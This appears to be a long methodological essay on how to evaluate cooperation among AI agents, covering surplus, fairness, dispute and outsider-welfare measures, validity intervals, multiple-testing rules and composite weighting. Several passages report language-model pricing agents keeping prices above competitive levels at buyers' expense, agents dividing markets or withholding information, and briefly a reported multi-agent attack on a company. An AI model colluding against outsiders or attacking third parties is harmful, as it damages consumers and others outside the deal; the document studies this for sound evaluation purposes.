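A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows what an equality measure misses. The payoffs below are a common textbook choice, and the baseline is the 1 point each player gets if both defect. The Gini coefficient uses payoffs rather than gains over the baseline, because it is undefined when both players gain zero, as they do under mutual defection.

| What the players do | Payoffs | Joint payoff | Gini | Both beat the baseline |
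|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| One exploits the other | 0 and 5 | 5 | 0.5 | No |

If equality is the only measure, two agents that ruin each other score as well as two that cooperate. Surplus has the opposite weakness, as Liang and Xu's bargaining experiment showed, because it doesn't measure how the gains are divided. For instance, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trust game in which one player invests, and the total is 20 whether the other player shares the returns equally or keeps them all.

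Huynh and colleagues found the first problem on a large scale, in 12,000 pairs of agents that played the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They plotted each pair's equality (defined as 1 − Gini) against its joint welfare and got a V shape. Equality was high among pairs that defected throughout and earned little, fell where one player exploited the other, and rose again toward 1 among pairs that cooperated and earned a lot.

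Much of this shape follows from the rules. Players who make the same choice in a round earn the same amount, so a gap can only come from rounds in which one cooperates and the other defects. Huynh and colleagues scaled payoffs from 0 to 1, so each such round contributed a gap of 1 in favor of the defector. If A exploits B in three of the ten rounds and B exploits A in one, the average gap per round is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Across all pairs, the gap had a correlation of 0.90 with the total amount of exploitation. Huynh and colleagues conclude that inequality in this game measures a failure to coordinate, not an agent's preference about how to share.

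The correlation is imperfect because exploitation in one direction cancels exploitation in the other. Two players who take turns cheating each other five times each end up with no gap. They would be among the 31.9% of pairs with no gap, along with pairs that always cooperated and pairs that always defected.

Every model's rate of cooperation changed with the payoff scale, in some cases by a lot, but the equality measure (the gap between partners) showed no trend (*p* = 0.85). An evaluator who tracked only fairness would also have missed the effect of the scale.

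### Dispute avoidance

The evaluator should divide the count of each type of dispute by the number of times it could have happened, because an agent that makes a thousand deals will have more disputes than one that makes ten. Dispute avoidance is then 1 minus this rate.

| Event | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Negotiations that ended without a deal | Negotiations in which some deal would have benefited both sides |
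| Breach | Promises the agent did not keep | Promises that fell due |
| Retaliation | Harmful acts in reply to a wrong | Wrongs the agent suffered |
| Escalation | Appeals to a third party | Disagreements that talks failed to settle |

The board game shows why the second column is not enough. An enforceable contract that specified who would pay for which squares reduced the number of informal promises by 38%. Without such contracts, the models broke on average 32% of their promises. At the same rate, 100 promises would have led to 32 breaches and 62 promises to about 20, so the number of breaches would have fallen by more than a third even though the agents had become no more reliable.

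The deadlock rate is calculated only over cases in which some deal could have helped both sides. On the boards where both players can finish alone, neither loses anything by refusing to trade, so counting a refusal as deadlock would penalize an agent for a correct decision.

The same agent can do well on one of the four rates and poorly on another, so it is best to report them separately. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, broke only 1% of its informal promises, while Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 67% of the contracts it negotiated, compared with an average of 86%.

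A breach rate usually mixes agents that refuse to keep a promise with agents that are unable to. In the board game, a player that ran out of chips counted the same as one that refused to hand them over. Yadav and colleagues separated unwillingness from incompetence by automating different parts of the task. In one version of their experiment, the software made all requests for information, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In another, it answered all requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit their work. Groups of o3 completed 15% of the maximum in the first version and 95% in the second, which suggests that they knew how to do the task but withheld or delayed information. For Gemini-2.5-Flash the figures were 86% and 26%, which fits an agent that helps readily but organizes its own work badly.

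In the same study, the response rate has a numerator that doesn't match its denominator. The rate divides the truthful answers an agent sends by the requests it receives, but the numerator also includes information that nobody requested. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 108%. An agent that ignored 20 of 100 requests, answered the rest and volunteered 28 other pieces of information would get the same score, which wouldn't show the 20 ignored requests.

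The more serious error is to assume that fewer disputes are always better. An agent that accepts every first offer and tolerates broken promises never deadlocks, retaliates or escalates, but its owner may be getting only 5% of the surplus. The evaluator can detect this by looking at dispute rates alongside the agent's own gains. She can also test whether the agent objects when a scripted counterpart makes an offer below the agent's baseline or breaks a promise.

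Some retaliation is also useful to others. Tewolde and colleagues compare four mechanisms that can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. Two of them, repeated play and reputation, work because a player who cheats can expect worse treatment later. The paper calls players that always cooperate "second-order free riders" because they leave everyone else to punish cheats. An evaluator should therefore count unprovoked harm separately from retaliation for a breach, and record how large the retaliation was. In Cleanup, where an apple is worth 1 point, punishing another player takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the punisher, so one act of revenge destroys the value of 51 apples.

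### Outsider welfare

Two parties can avoid disputes by agreeing, openly or not, to let somebody else pay. To measure outsider welfare, the evaluator adds up the outsiders' gains and losses. With *k* for each outsider, *t* for each period, and *a* for the payoff the outsider would have had under some alternative:

outsider welfare = Σₖ Σₜ (*u*ₖₜ − *a*ₖₜ)

Suppose two seller agents supply the same product, which costs 8 per unit to make. They raise the price from 10 to 12, and sales fall from 100 units to 80. Their combined profit rises from (10 − 8) × 100 = 200 to (12 − 8) × 80 = 320, a gain of 120. Buyers pay 2 more for each of the 80 units still sold, or 160 in total. They valued the 20 units no longer sold at between 10 and 12 each, so if demand is linear, they lose an average of 1 on each of these units, or 20 in total. The buyers' combined loss is 180, which is 60 more than the sellers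 gain.

An evaluator who looked only at the sellers would score them well. Their highest possible joint profit is 360, at a price of 14, so they have captured 120 of the attainable surplus of 160, or 75%. If they split the sales equally, each gains 60 and the Gini is 0. Both have beaten their baselines, and neither has undercut the other or broken a promise.

The evaluator's choice of baseline determines whether she finds that the buyers have lost anything. For the parties to a deal, the baseline is usually no deal. If she uses the same baseline for the buyers, she will compare the price of 12 with a market in which nobody sells the product, and find that they are better off.

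| Alternative to a price of 12 | Buyers' gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody sells the product | +320 |
| The earlier price of 10 | −180 |
| A price equal to the cost of 8 | −400 |

Few people would use the first alternative to judge two sellers who were already in the market. The second shows what the agents changed, and the third shows how far the market is from full competition. A fourth alternative, what happens when an ordinary agent plays the same role, may be best for comparing agents. In the valve case, the evaluator would measure how much the smaller company loses when a typical purchasing agent buys the valves.

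The evaluator also has to decide who counts as an outsider, preferably by listing them before the test. The valve contract affects the smaller company, its workers and its customers. It also affects any other supplier that wins the smaller company's business, and that supplier may well gain. The evaluator must not count the same loss twice. If the smaller company passes $100,000 of its $300,000 loss on to its customers through higher prices, the company bears $200,000 and the customers $100,000, and the total is still $300,000. She should also report the largest individual loss, because a total of zero can hide a large loss to one person that is offset by gains to others. The choice of weights determines how much each person's gain or loss counts.

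When outcomes are measured can matter just as much. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets in which conventional pricing algorithms, learning only from their own profits, took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. A test of a few thousand periods would have recorded harm to buyers that eventually disappears. Looking only at the final prices would have missed the long stretch in which buyers paid too much.

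The typical error with outsiders is simply to have no data on them and to treat the blank as a zero.

### Language models that keep prices high

Language models have raised prices by about 20%, as in the example, without being instructed to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two competing firms its own pricing agent. The agents saw both firms' past prices and had plain-language instructions to maximize long-term profit. They could not communicate and were not told that their competitor was a machine. They quickly arrived at prices well above the competitive level, at consumers' expense. The result also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

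Small differences in the wording of the instructions changed how much the consumers paid. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. When they instead mentioned that a lower price can increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also investigated why the agents kept prices high. They stopped a simulation partway, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A price war is a dispute between sellers that benefits buyers, so these agents would have scored well on a measure of dispute avoidance for behavior that harmed their customers.

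In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depends on the sellers being alike. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public, and made agents patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
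| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents priced at about the competitive level. When a patient agent faced an older type of learning algorithm, prices were only 2% to 8% above that level.

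Harm to buyers therefore depends on the other sellers in the market as well as on the agent itself. An evaluator who tests each agent only against a copy of itself would get 22%, which is too high for a market of varied sellers and too low for one with three patient agents. Bichler and colleagues add that the harm also depends on how a firm sets up the agent. In a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, agents that chose one price per period from a full history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. When agents that received only summaries and updated a range of likely prices every 25 periods played each other, their prices moved gradually toward the competitive level. The measure of effects on outsiders has to come from a test in which the agent receives the same information and produces the same kind of output as it will in use.

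Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law. An evaluator can measure the price without settling whether the agents colluded, and Keppo and colleagues argue that a high price harms consumers whatever process produced it. Looking for an agreement could even mislead her, because the agents may not have exchanged any messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms with a memory of earlier rounds divided up markets between them without communicating. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping agents.

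All of this evidence comes from simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues note that firms have only recently begun to let language models set prices, so there is not yet enough public data to check how often this happens in real markets.

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm an outsider when nobody is selling anything. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to a report by the evaluation organization METR, summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

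### What studies of cooperative agents record

Researchers have long used several measures side by side. In 2017 Perolat and colleagues proposed four for agents that harvest a shared resource: efficiency (the total reward), equality (based on the Gini coefficient), sustainability (how late in the game agents still collect rewards) and peace (how rarely agents attack each other). All four cover only the players, so they leave out effects on outsiders.

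Later studies have mostly kept to this pattern. The table shows the main measures of three of them.

| Study | Joint surplus | Fairness | Disputes | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Total reward | Equality of rewards | No headline measure | None |
| *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* | Total score as a share of the maximum | Gini, and whether both beat their baselines | Share of promises broken | None |
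| Yadav and colleagues | Tasks completed as a share of the maximum | Gini | Share of requests answered | None |

Tewolde and colleagues likewise judge their mechanisms by the payoffs of the agents in the game. The main result of the pricing studies is instead how far the price exceeds the competitive level, which measures harm to outsiders, and they treat the sellers' success in keeping it there as the problem. Two agents equally willing to forgo a quick profit for a lasting arrangement could thus get a good mark from one group of researchers and a bad one from the other.

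Designers of games could easily close the gap by adding a third party that makes no moves but gains or loses from what the players do. The original story of the prisoner's dilemma already includes one, the police, who get no confession if the two suspects cooperate with each other by keeping silent. Huynh and colleagues used a version of this story and told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish. Qwen3 235B chose the cooperative option 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% of the time when told to be selfish. Huynh and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the story does not specify whether the agent should cooperate with its partner in crime or with the authorities.

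## Testing a cooperation measure against each outcome separately

Once an evaluator has measured the four outcomes, she can check a cooperation test against them one at a time. Before she sees any results, she writes down which outcomes she will use, how she will measure each, and which agents she will include. She then correlates the test scores with each outcome, reports every coefficient with its interval, and only then interprets the pattern. If she chose the outcomes after seeing the data, she could try a dozen measures of fairness and keep the one the test happened to predict.

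The interval shows how far the coefficient could be from the true value because she studied a limited number of agents. For a correlation *r* across *n* agents, she first converts *r* to *z* = artanh(*r*), which stretches the scale near −1 and +1. She then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3) and converts both results back to correlations. If the agents are independent of one another, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true correlation. The table shows these intervals for the made-up test of 40 agents in the first section.

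| Criterion | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| Fairness of the split | 0.00 | −0.31 to 0.31 |
| Dispute avoidance | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| Outsider welfare | −0.40 | −0.63 to −0.10 |

These results support the claims that agents with higher scores create more surplus and do more harm to outsiders. They don't rule out a link between the test and fairness, since a true correlation of 0.3 in either direction would fit the data. They also don't show that the test predicts surplus better than it predicts disputes, because the difference between those two coefficients is 0.20, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.58 that includes zero.

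### Six games and four science tasks

Kumar and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their study of 41 open-weight models from 12 families. In each game, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five, usually for three rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of 50 or more simulations.

| Game | Main rule | What the score records | Best value for the players |
|---|---|---|---|
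| Weakest-Link | Each earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own | Average effort | 10 |
| Common-Pool Resource | Each takes 0 to 10 from a pool of 100; the remainder triples and all share it equally | Average amount taken | 0 |
| The same with sanctions | Players can also spend 1 token to cost a member of their own group 2 | Average amount taken | 0 |
| Collective Risk | Unless players contribute 100 in total over ten rounds, they have a 50% chance of losing all their savings | Average contribution per round | 1 |
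| O-Ring | Players withdraw 0 to 10 from a pool of 200 to raise their quality, and the qualities within a group multiply | Average withdrawal | 6 |
| Public Goods | Players keep tokens, give them to their own group or give them to everyone | Average gift to their own group | 10 |

A higher score doesn't always mean more cooperation. In O-Ring, both groups must produce at least 50 for anyone to earn the reward of 20. If everyone withdraws 10, both groups reach 50 and each player earns 20 − 10 = 10. If everyone withdraws 6, each group still produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ = 54, where 0.7 is the share of the pool that remains, and each player earns 14. If everyone withdraws 5, production falls to 23 and each player loses 5. Withdrawing less therefore helps the other players down to 6 but hurts them below that.

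Some small models also chose numbers near 10 whatever the game. They made almost the maximum effort in Weakest-Link, which looks very cooperative. But they also took nearly everything they could from the common pool and contributed about nine times the fair share in Collective Risk. For these models, high effort in Weakest-Link may only reflect a habit of picking large numbers.

The science tasks used synthetic data on animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers or the location of natural resources. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence. The first team prepared the data, the second built a model, the third evaluated it and the fourth wrote the report. They shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10. The researchers varied the task, the budget, how much of the budget the agents could see, team size, and whether the prompt asked agents to think about what others know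 and want. They ran 3,473 combinations of model and condition.

GPT-5.4-mini, which was not one of the models being tested, graded the reports on how well they captured the true patterns in the data (accuracy), how sound and well presented their methods were (quality), and how many of the seven required sections had real content (completeness).

### Which games predicted which outcomes

Besides the six game scores, the regression for each outcome included the experimental conditions, the model's size, whether it used extended reasoning, and its scores on benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. The table shows how much each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a game score was one standard deviation higher, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

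| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) | −0.039 (−0.065 to −0.013) | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) |
| Common-pool taking | −0.065 (−0.082 to −0.047) | 0.651 (0.597 to 0.705) | 0.043 (−0.041 to 0.130) |
| Common-pool taking with sanctions | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | −0.520 (−0.578 to −0.464) | 0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) |
| Collective Risk contribution | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) | 0.013 (0.010 to 0.015) | −0.023 (−0.027 to −0.019) |
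| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 (−0.028 to −0.017) | −0.162 (−0.176 to −0.148) | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) |
| Public Goods gift to own group | −0.052 (−0.070 to −0.034) | 0.151 (0.108 to 0.194) | −0.268 (−0.342 to −0.195) |

Only O-Ring withdrawal was associated in the same direction with all three outcomes. Larger gifts in Public Goods, for example, went with higher quality but lower accuracy and completeness. Kumar and colleagues' interpretation of the O-Ring result, that conserving shared resources helps a team, is right only for models that withdrew more than 6.

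Of the 18 intervals, 17 exclude zero, but Kumar and colleagues also published a smaller analysis, of 34 of the models in 1,462 conditions, with different results. In the smaller analysis, Weakest-Link effort had a coefficient of +0.091 for quality and +0.150 for completeness, and taking from the common pool despite sanctions had a coefficient of −0.578 for completeness. All three coefficients have the opposite sign in the larger analysis, and their intervals exclude zero in both. The larger analysis used seven more models and more than twice as many conditions, and it added the mathematics control, so it is hard to say which change reversed the signs. The coefficient for O-Ring withdrawal was negative for every outcome in both analyses.

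The intervals are probably too narrow because the regression doesn't account for similarities between conditions that use the same model. A model's game score is the same in every condition, so the 3,473 conditions provide only 41 different values of each score. If a fifth of the unexplained variation is shared by conditions with the same model, then with about 85 conditions per model, the intervals should be √(1 + 84 × 0.2) = 4.2 times as wide. The intervals for the O-Ring coefficients for quality and completeness would still exclude zero, but none of the three Weakest-Link intervals would. The number of conditions also ranged from 6 for one model to 179 for another, so some models influenced the results far more than others.

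Another problem is that the regression estimates the game scores and their effects together, so the science results can influence the scores meant to predict them. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by estimating the scores from the games alone and rerunning the regression. All the signs stayed the same, and the O-Ring coefficients changed little. But for quality, the coefficient for common-pool taking fell from 0.651 to 0.418, and the coefficient for common-pool taking with sanctions halved, from −0.520 to −0.261. Kumar and colleagues conclude that there was little leakage, which seems fair for O-Ring but not for the two common-pool games.

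### What the science tasks could not test

Accuracy, quality and completeness all describe the team's report. They come closest to measuring joint surplus, though the study did not subtract what one agent could have achieved alone. The agents had no separate gains to divide, and no outsider gained or lost from their work, so the results don't measure fairness or outsider welfare. The Public Goods game does include people outside the group, but its score counts only gifts to a player's own group, so a model that gives everything to its own group and nothing to the other gets the highest possible score.

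The researchers could have measured disputes with data they already had. Teams could ask an earlier team to redo its work, and the software logged these requests. The share that the earlier team refused or ignored would be a rough measure of deadlock.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models, offers some evidence on fairness from another set of games. It compares how often a model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma with how much it demands in bargaining. Demands fell between 32% and 51% of the total whatever the cooperation rate, and the paper concludes that the two are unrelated. But with only 25 models, even a correlation of zero would have a confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.40. Anthropic's models, which cooperated most, demanded 32% to 41% in one bargaining game, and OpenAI's newest models, which included the least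 cooperative, demanded more. This suggests a modest relationship could exist.

### How much 41 models can show

If an evaluator finds a correlation of 0.35 across 41 independent models, its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.59. The test would be nearly useless at the bottom of that range and about as good as the best methods of selecting employees at the top. With 41 models, she has only a little over a 60% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.35 at the usual 5% significance level. She would need 62 models to raise this chance, called the power of the study, to 80%.

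But the 41 models in Kumar and colleagues' study are not independent. Ten belong to the Qwen3 family, and several of those are the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off. If each family counted only once, the study would have 12 observations, and the interval around 0.35 would run from −0.28 to 0.77. The right interval is somewhere between this one and the one that treats all 41 models as independent, depending on how similar the models within a family are.

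Models from the same developer can be very similar. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Anthropic's four most capable models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. But the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Treating every OpenAI model as a copy of the others would therefore discard information. It is better to include a term for model family in the analysis, then repeat the analysis leaving out each family in turn. If the coefficient disappears without Qwen3, it reflects something about Qwen3 and is not evidence about cooperation tests in general.

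The same changes between model generations limit how long a validity coefficient remains useful, so an evaluator who validated a test on last year's models has to validate it again on this year's.

### Unequal reliability looks like a real difference

A test can also appear to predict one outcome better than another merely because the evaluator measured the first one more carefully. The reliability of a criterion is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between agents instead of chance. If the test itself has no measurement error:

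observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the test's true correlation with both joint surplus and dispute avoidance is 0.40. The evaluator has payment records from many negotiations, so the reliability of surplus is 0.81 and she observes a correlation of 0.40 × √0.81 = 0.36. Disputes are rare, so their reliability is 0.25 and she observes 0.40 × √0.25 = 0.20. With 41 agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.60 for surplus and from −0.11 to 0.48 for disputes. She would probably report that the test predicts surplus but not disputes, although it predicts both equally well.

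To estimate reliability, she can divide each agent's negotiations at random into two halves, correlate the halves across agents, and adjust the result upward because each half contains only half the data. To estimate the true correlation, she can then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.40. But this also doubles the width of the interval, to between −0.23 and 0.96. The only real remedy is more data, and raising the reliability of the dispute measure from 0.25 to 0.81 takes about 13 times as many negotiations.

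Kumar and colleagues had a second language model grade 1,239 of the conditions. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness but only 0.59 for accuracy. If the judges' disagreement were the only source of error, a true correlation of 0.40 would be measured as 0.38 for quality and 0.31 for accuracy. This could explain a small part of why the games seemed to have less effect on accuracy. Most of the difference has other causes. One is that accuracy varied much less between reports, which makes the coefficient smaller for the same relationship. Two human experts who graded 50 reports also agreed least about accuracy, partly because they gave partial credit differently.

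Systematic errors in the predictor can do more damage to comparisons between outcomes than random errors, which lower every coefficient in the same proportion. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. These replacements made up 35.7% of the recorded moves in a game where two players try to choose the same word. After removing the invalid answers, Pechon-Elkins and Chun could no longer tell whether the correlation they had reported between different strategic abilities existed.

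Replacing invalid answers with a fixed move can even make a game score look valid when it isn't. If the fixed move were "cooperate", models that ran out of space because they reason at length would look cooperative. If long reasoning also helped them at work, the score would predict their performance without measuring cooperation. An evaluator should therefore exclude invalid answers and report how many each model gave.

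### Any outcome, all outcomes or one named in advance

Checking four coefficients instead of one makes a false positive more likely. If the test predicts nothing and the four checks are independent, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. For the 18 coefficients in the science study, it would be 60%, although chance alone would very rarely make 17 of them significant.

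Kumar and colleagues did correct for multiple tests in a side analysis of whether models that cooperate in games also use more cooperative language with their teammates. They looked at nine themes, such as deference and claiming credit. Four had intervals that excluded zero before the correction. None remained significant after it, though deference came close (*p* = 0.053).

Drug companies face the same problem when a trial measures several effects. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US agency that approves drugs, describes when a trial needs to succeed on only one of several outcomes, when it must succeed on all of them, and how to rank them. Its error rates are lower than those above (about 7% for three outcomes) because it counts only false results in the drug's favor. An evaluator of AI agents should count errors in both directions, since a false finding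 that a test predicts harm would also mislead people.

The table compares the rules for four independent outcomes. Power is 80% for each outcome at the 5% level.

| Rule for success | Chance of success if the test predicts nothing | Chance of success if it predicts all four |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome, each at 5% | 18.5% | 99.8% |
| Any outcome, each at 1.25% | 4.9% | 97.9% |
| All four outcomes, each at 5% | Less than 0.001% | 41% |
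| One outcome named in advance, at 5% | 5% | 80% |

The "any" rule suits cases where one effect is valuable by itself and nobody knows which to expect. The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed healing or reduce scarring. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes. With four outcomes and 41 models, this raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.31 to 0.38. The Holm procedure is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, and so on until one fails. With *p*-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are under Holm. With either correction, the evaluator can claim only that the test predicts the outcomes that passed, not that it predicts cooperation in general.

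That broader claim needs the "all" rule. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, because a drug that did only one would not count as effective. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, but it often rejects good measures. With 80% power for each of four independent outcomes, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴ = 41%. To raise that chance to 80%, the evaluator needs about 95% power for each outcome, which takes roughly 100 independent models if the measure's true correlation with each outcome is 0.35. The loss of power is smaller when the outcomes are positively correlated with each other. The FDA advises careful thought before requiring more than two outcomes, and it does not allow companies to relax the significance level to recover the lost power.

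Under the third rule, the evaluator names a primary outcome and tests the others only if the cooperation measure predicts that one. This lets her test the outcome that matters most to the decision at the full 5% significance level. A regulator might choose outsider welfare, while a firm might choose its own surplus. The drawback is that the other outcomes get no formal test if the measure fails to predict the primary one. She should still publish their coefficients and intervals, labeled as exploratory.

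For most published tests of AI agents, the third rule is probably the best, provided the evaluator names both the decision and the outcome in the report. But none of the rules is enough to show that a test is safe to use. A coefficient for outsider welfare may be non-significant only because the study is small. With 41 models and an observed correlation of zero, the confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.31, so selecting high scorers could still do considerable harm. An evaluator who observes a correlation of zero would need about 385 independent agents to rule out one worse than −0.10. Few studies will have that many, and researchers with fewer should report how much harm their data can't rule out.

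### When the coefficients disagree

If all four coefficients were clearly positive, a buyer could prefer the agent with the higher score whatever her priorities. But in the made-up example, an agent one standard deviation above average on the test should on average be 0.50 standard deviations above average on joint surplus and 0.40 below average on outsider welfare. Testing more agents and measuring better would make both figures more precise, but would not show whether the extra surplus is worth the harm. Anyone choosing an agent will have to weigh the outcomes against each other and, as Schmidt and Kaplan warned, may never write the weights down.

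## How the weights in a composite change the validity result

Given the weights, a short formula calculates the validity of the weighted total from the validity coefficients for the separate outcomes and the correlations among those outcomes. The formula also shows how much the total's validity depends on the weights. In one data set on bank tellers, the same test looks useful or worthless depending on how the psychologist combines five records of the tellers' work.

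### The formula

Suppose the evaluator has standardized every outcome, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the agents. The composite is *C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …, where each *z* is an outcome and each *w* is its weight. She wants the correlation between *C* and the test score, which is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their averages) divided by the product of their standard deviations.

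The covariance between a standardized test and a standardized outcome equals their correlation, which is the test's validity coefficient for that outcome. Multiplying the outcome by a weight multiplies the covariance by the same weight. Covariances add, so the test's covariance with the composite is the sum of each outcome's weight times its validity coefficient.

The test's standard deviation is 1, so that leaves the composite's. As Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores*, a textbook chapter, explains, the variance of a weighted sum is the total of all the entries in the table of covariances, after multiplying each entry by the weights of the two outcomes it links. The standard deviation is the square root of that total. This gives:

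validity of the composite = **w**′**r** / √(**w**′**Rw**)

- **w** is the list of weights.
- **r** is the list of separate validity coefficients.
- **R** is the table of correlations among the outcomes, with a 1 wherever an outcome meets itself.
- **w**′**r** means: multiply each coefficient by its weight and add up the results.
- **w**′**Rw** means: multiply each entry of **R** by the weight of its row and the weight of its column, and add up the results.

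Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40 for joint surplus and 0.35 for dispute avoidance, the two outcomes correlate at 0.5, and both have a weight of 1. The numerator is 0.75 and the denominator is √(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.73, so the composite's validity is 0.43. If the outcomes were uncorrelated, the validity would be 0.53, and if they were perfectly correlated, it would be 0.375, the plain average. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the validity, because only the ratios between weights matter.

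### Four sets of weights for 157 bank tellers

Dailey gave 157 tellers from four banking organizations a 20-minute test of handling money and making change. He then collected five criteria for each teller over three months and standardized them. He reversed the supervisors' ratings so that low values are good on all five criteria, so a negative correlation means that tellers with higher test scores tended to perform better.

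| Criterion | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|
| Cash overages (dollars too many in the till) | 0.02 |
| Cash shortages (dollars too few) | 0.05 |
| Number of overages and shortages | −0.14 |
| Supervisor's rating, reversed | −0.27 |
| Customer complaints | −0.11 |

Overages and shortages correlate at 0.94. No other pair of criteria correlates above 0.27, and several are close to zero.

Dailey combined the five criteria in four ways. One used equal weights. Another weighted each criterion by its average correlation with the other four, which favors what the criteria have in common. A third used the inverse of that average, which favors what is unique to each. For the fourth, six teller supervisors each divided 100 points among the criteria according to their relevance to making change.

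The formula reproduces all four of his results from the separate correlations. With equal weights, the five validities add up to −0.45 and the 25 entries of **R** add up to 8.08, so the composite's validity is −0.45 / √8.08 = −0.158. The weights in the table follow the order of the criteria above.

| Weighting | Weights | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.158 | −0.16 |
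| Average correlation | 0.31, 0.32, 0.18, 0.06, 0.03 | −0.032 | −0.03 |
| Inverse of the average | 3.23, 3.13, 5.56, 16.67, 33.33 | −0.224 | −0.22 |
| Supervisors' points | 0.20, 0.21, 0.32, 0.13, 0.14 | −0.132 | −0.13 |

(The thesis's printed formula for the last row lists complaints twice and omits overages, but its text gives overages 20 points.)

The results for equal weights and for the inverse of the average are statistically significant, and the other two are not. But dividing the results this way exaggerates some of the differences between them. The equal-weight composite and the supervisors' composite share 94% of their variance, so they rank the tellers almost identically. The 95% interval runs from −0.31 to just below zero for the equal-weight composite and from −0.28 to 0.03 for the supervisors' composite. A psychologist who reported that the test predicts one composite but not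 the other would be relying on a difference of 0.03 in validity.

The gap between −0.03 and −0.22 is more serious, since those two composites share only 8% of their variance. The separate correlations show that the test predicts supervisors' ratings but has almost no relation to the amounts of cash over or short. The gap arises because weighting by average correlation puts most of the weight on the cash amounts, while weighting by the inverse puts most of it on complaints and ratings.

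The higher figure doesn't make the inverse the better choice. The inverse gives complaints the largest weight because they correlate with nothing else, as one would also expect if they were mostly chance. With 157 tellers, a column of random numbers would typically get a weight of about 16, roughly five times that of either cash amount. Dailey had no way to estimate the reliability of any of the five criteria, so he could not tell whether a criterion measured a unique outcome or was mostly noise.

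The composite's validity can vary more widely than these four results show. If no weight is negative, it can be anywhere from about −0.30, when most of the weight is on ratings and none is on the cash amounts, to 0.05, when all the weight is on shortages.

Simulations suggest that the validities of other tests can vary as widely. Murphy and Shiarella (1997), in *Implications of the multidimensional nature of job performance*, simulated the use of ability and personality tests to predict a composite of how well people do their own tasks and how much they help the organization in other ways. They varied the weights of both the tests and the outcomes, and 95% of the resulting validities fell between 0.20 and 0.78. The effective weights of the outcomes explained 34% of the variation. Murphy and Shiarella concluded that a test's validity may carry over from one organization to another less well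 than studies of single outcomes suggest, because organizations define good performance differently.

The weights can also change which tests a firm uses and whom it hires. Hattrup, Rock and Scalia (1997) used a similar simulation to study how the balance between task performance and other contributions affects the weight given to each test, the share of minority applicants hired, and the performance a firm can expect.

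### Nominal and effective weights

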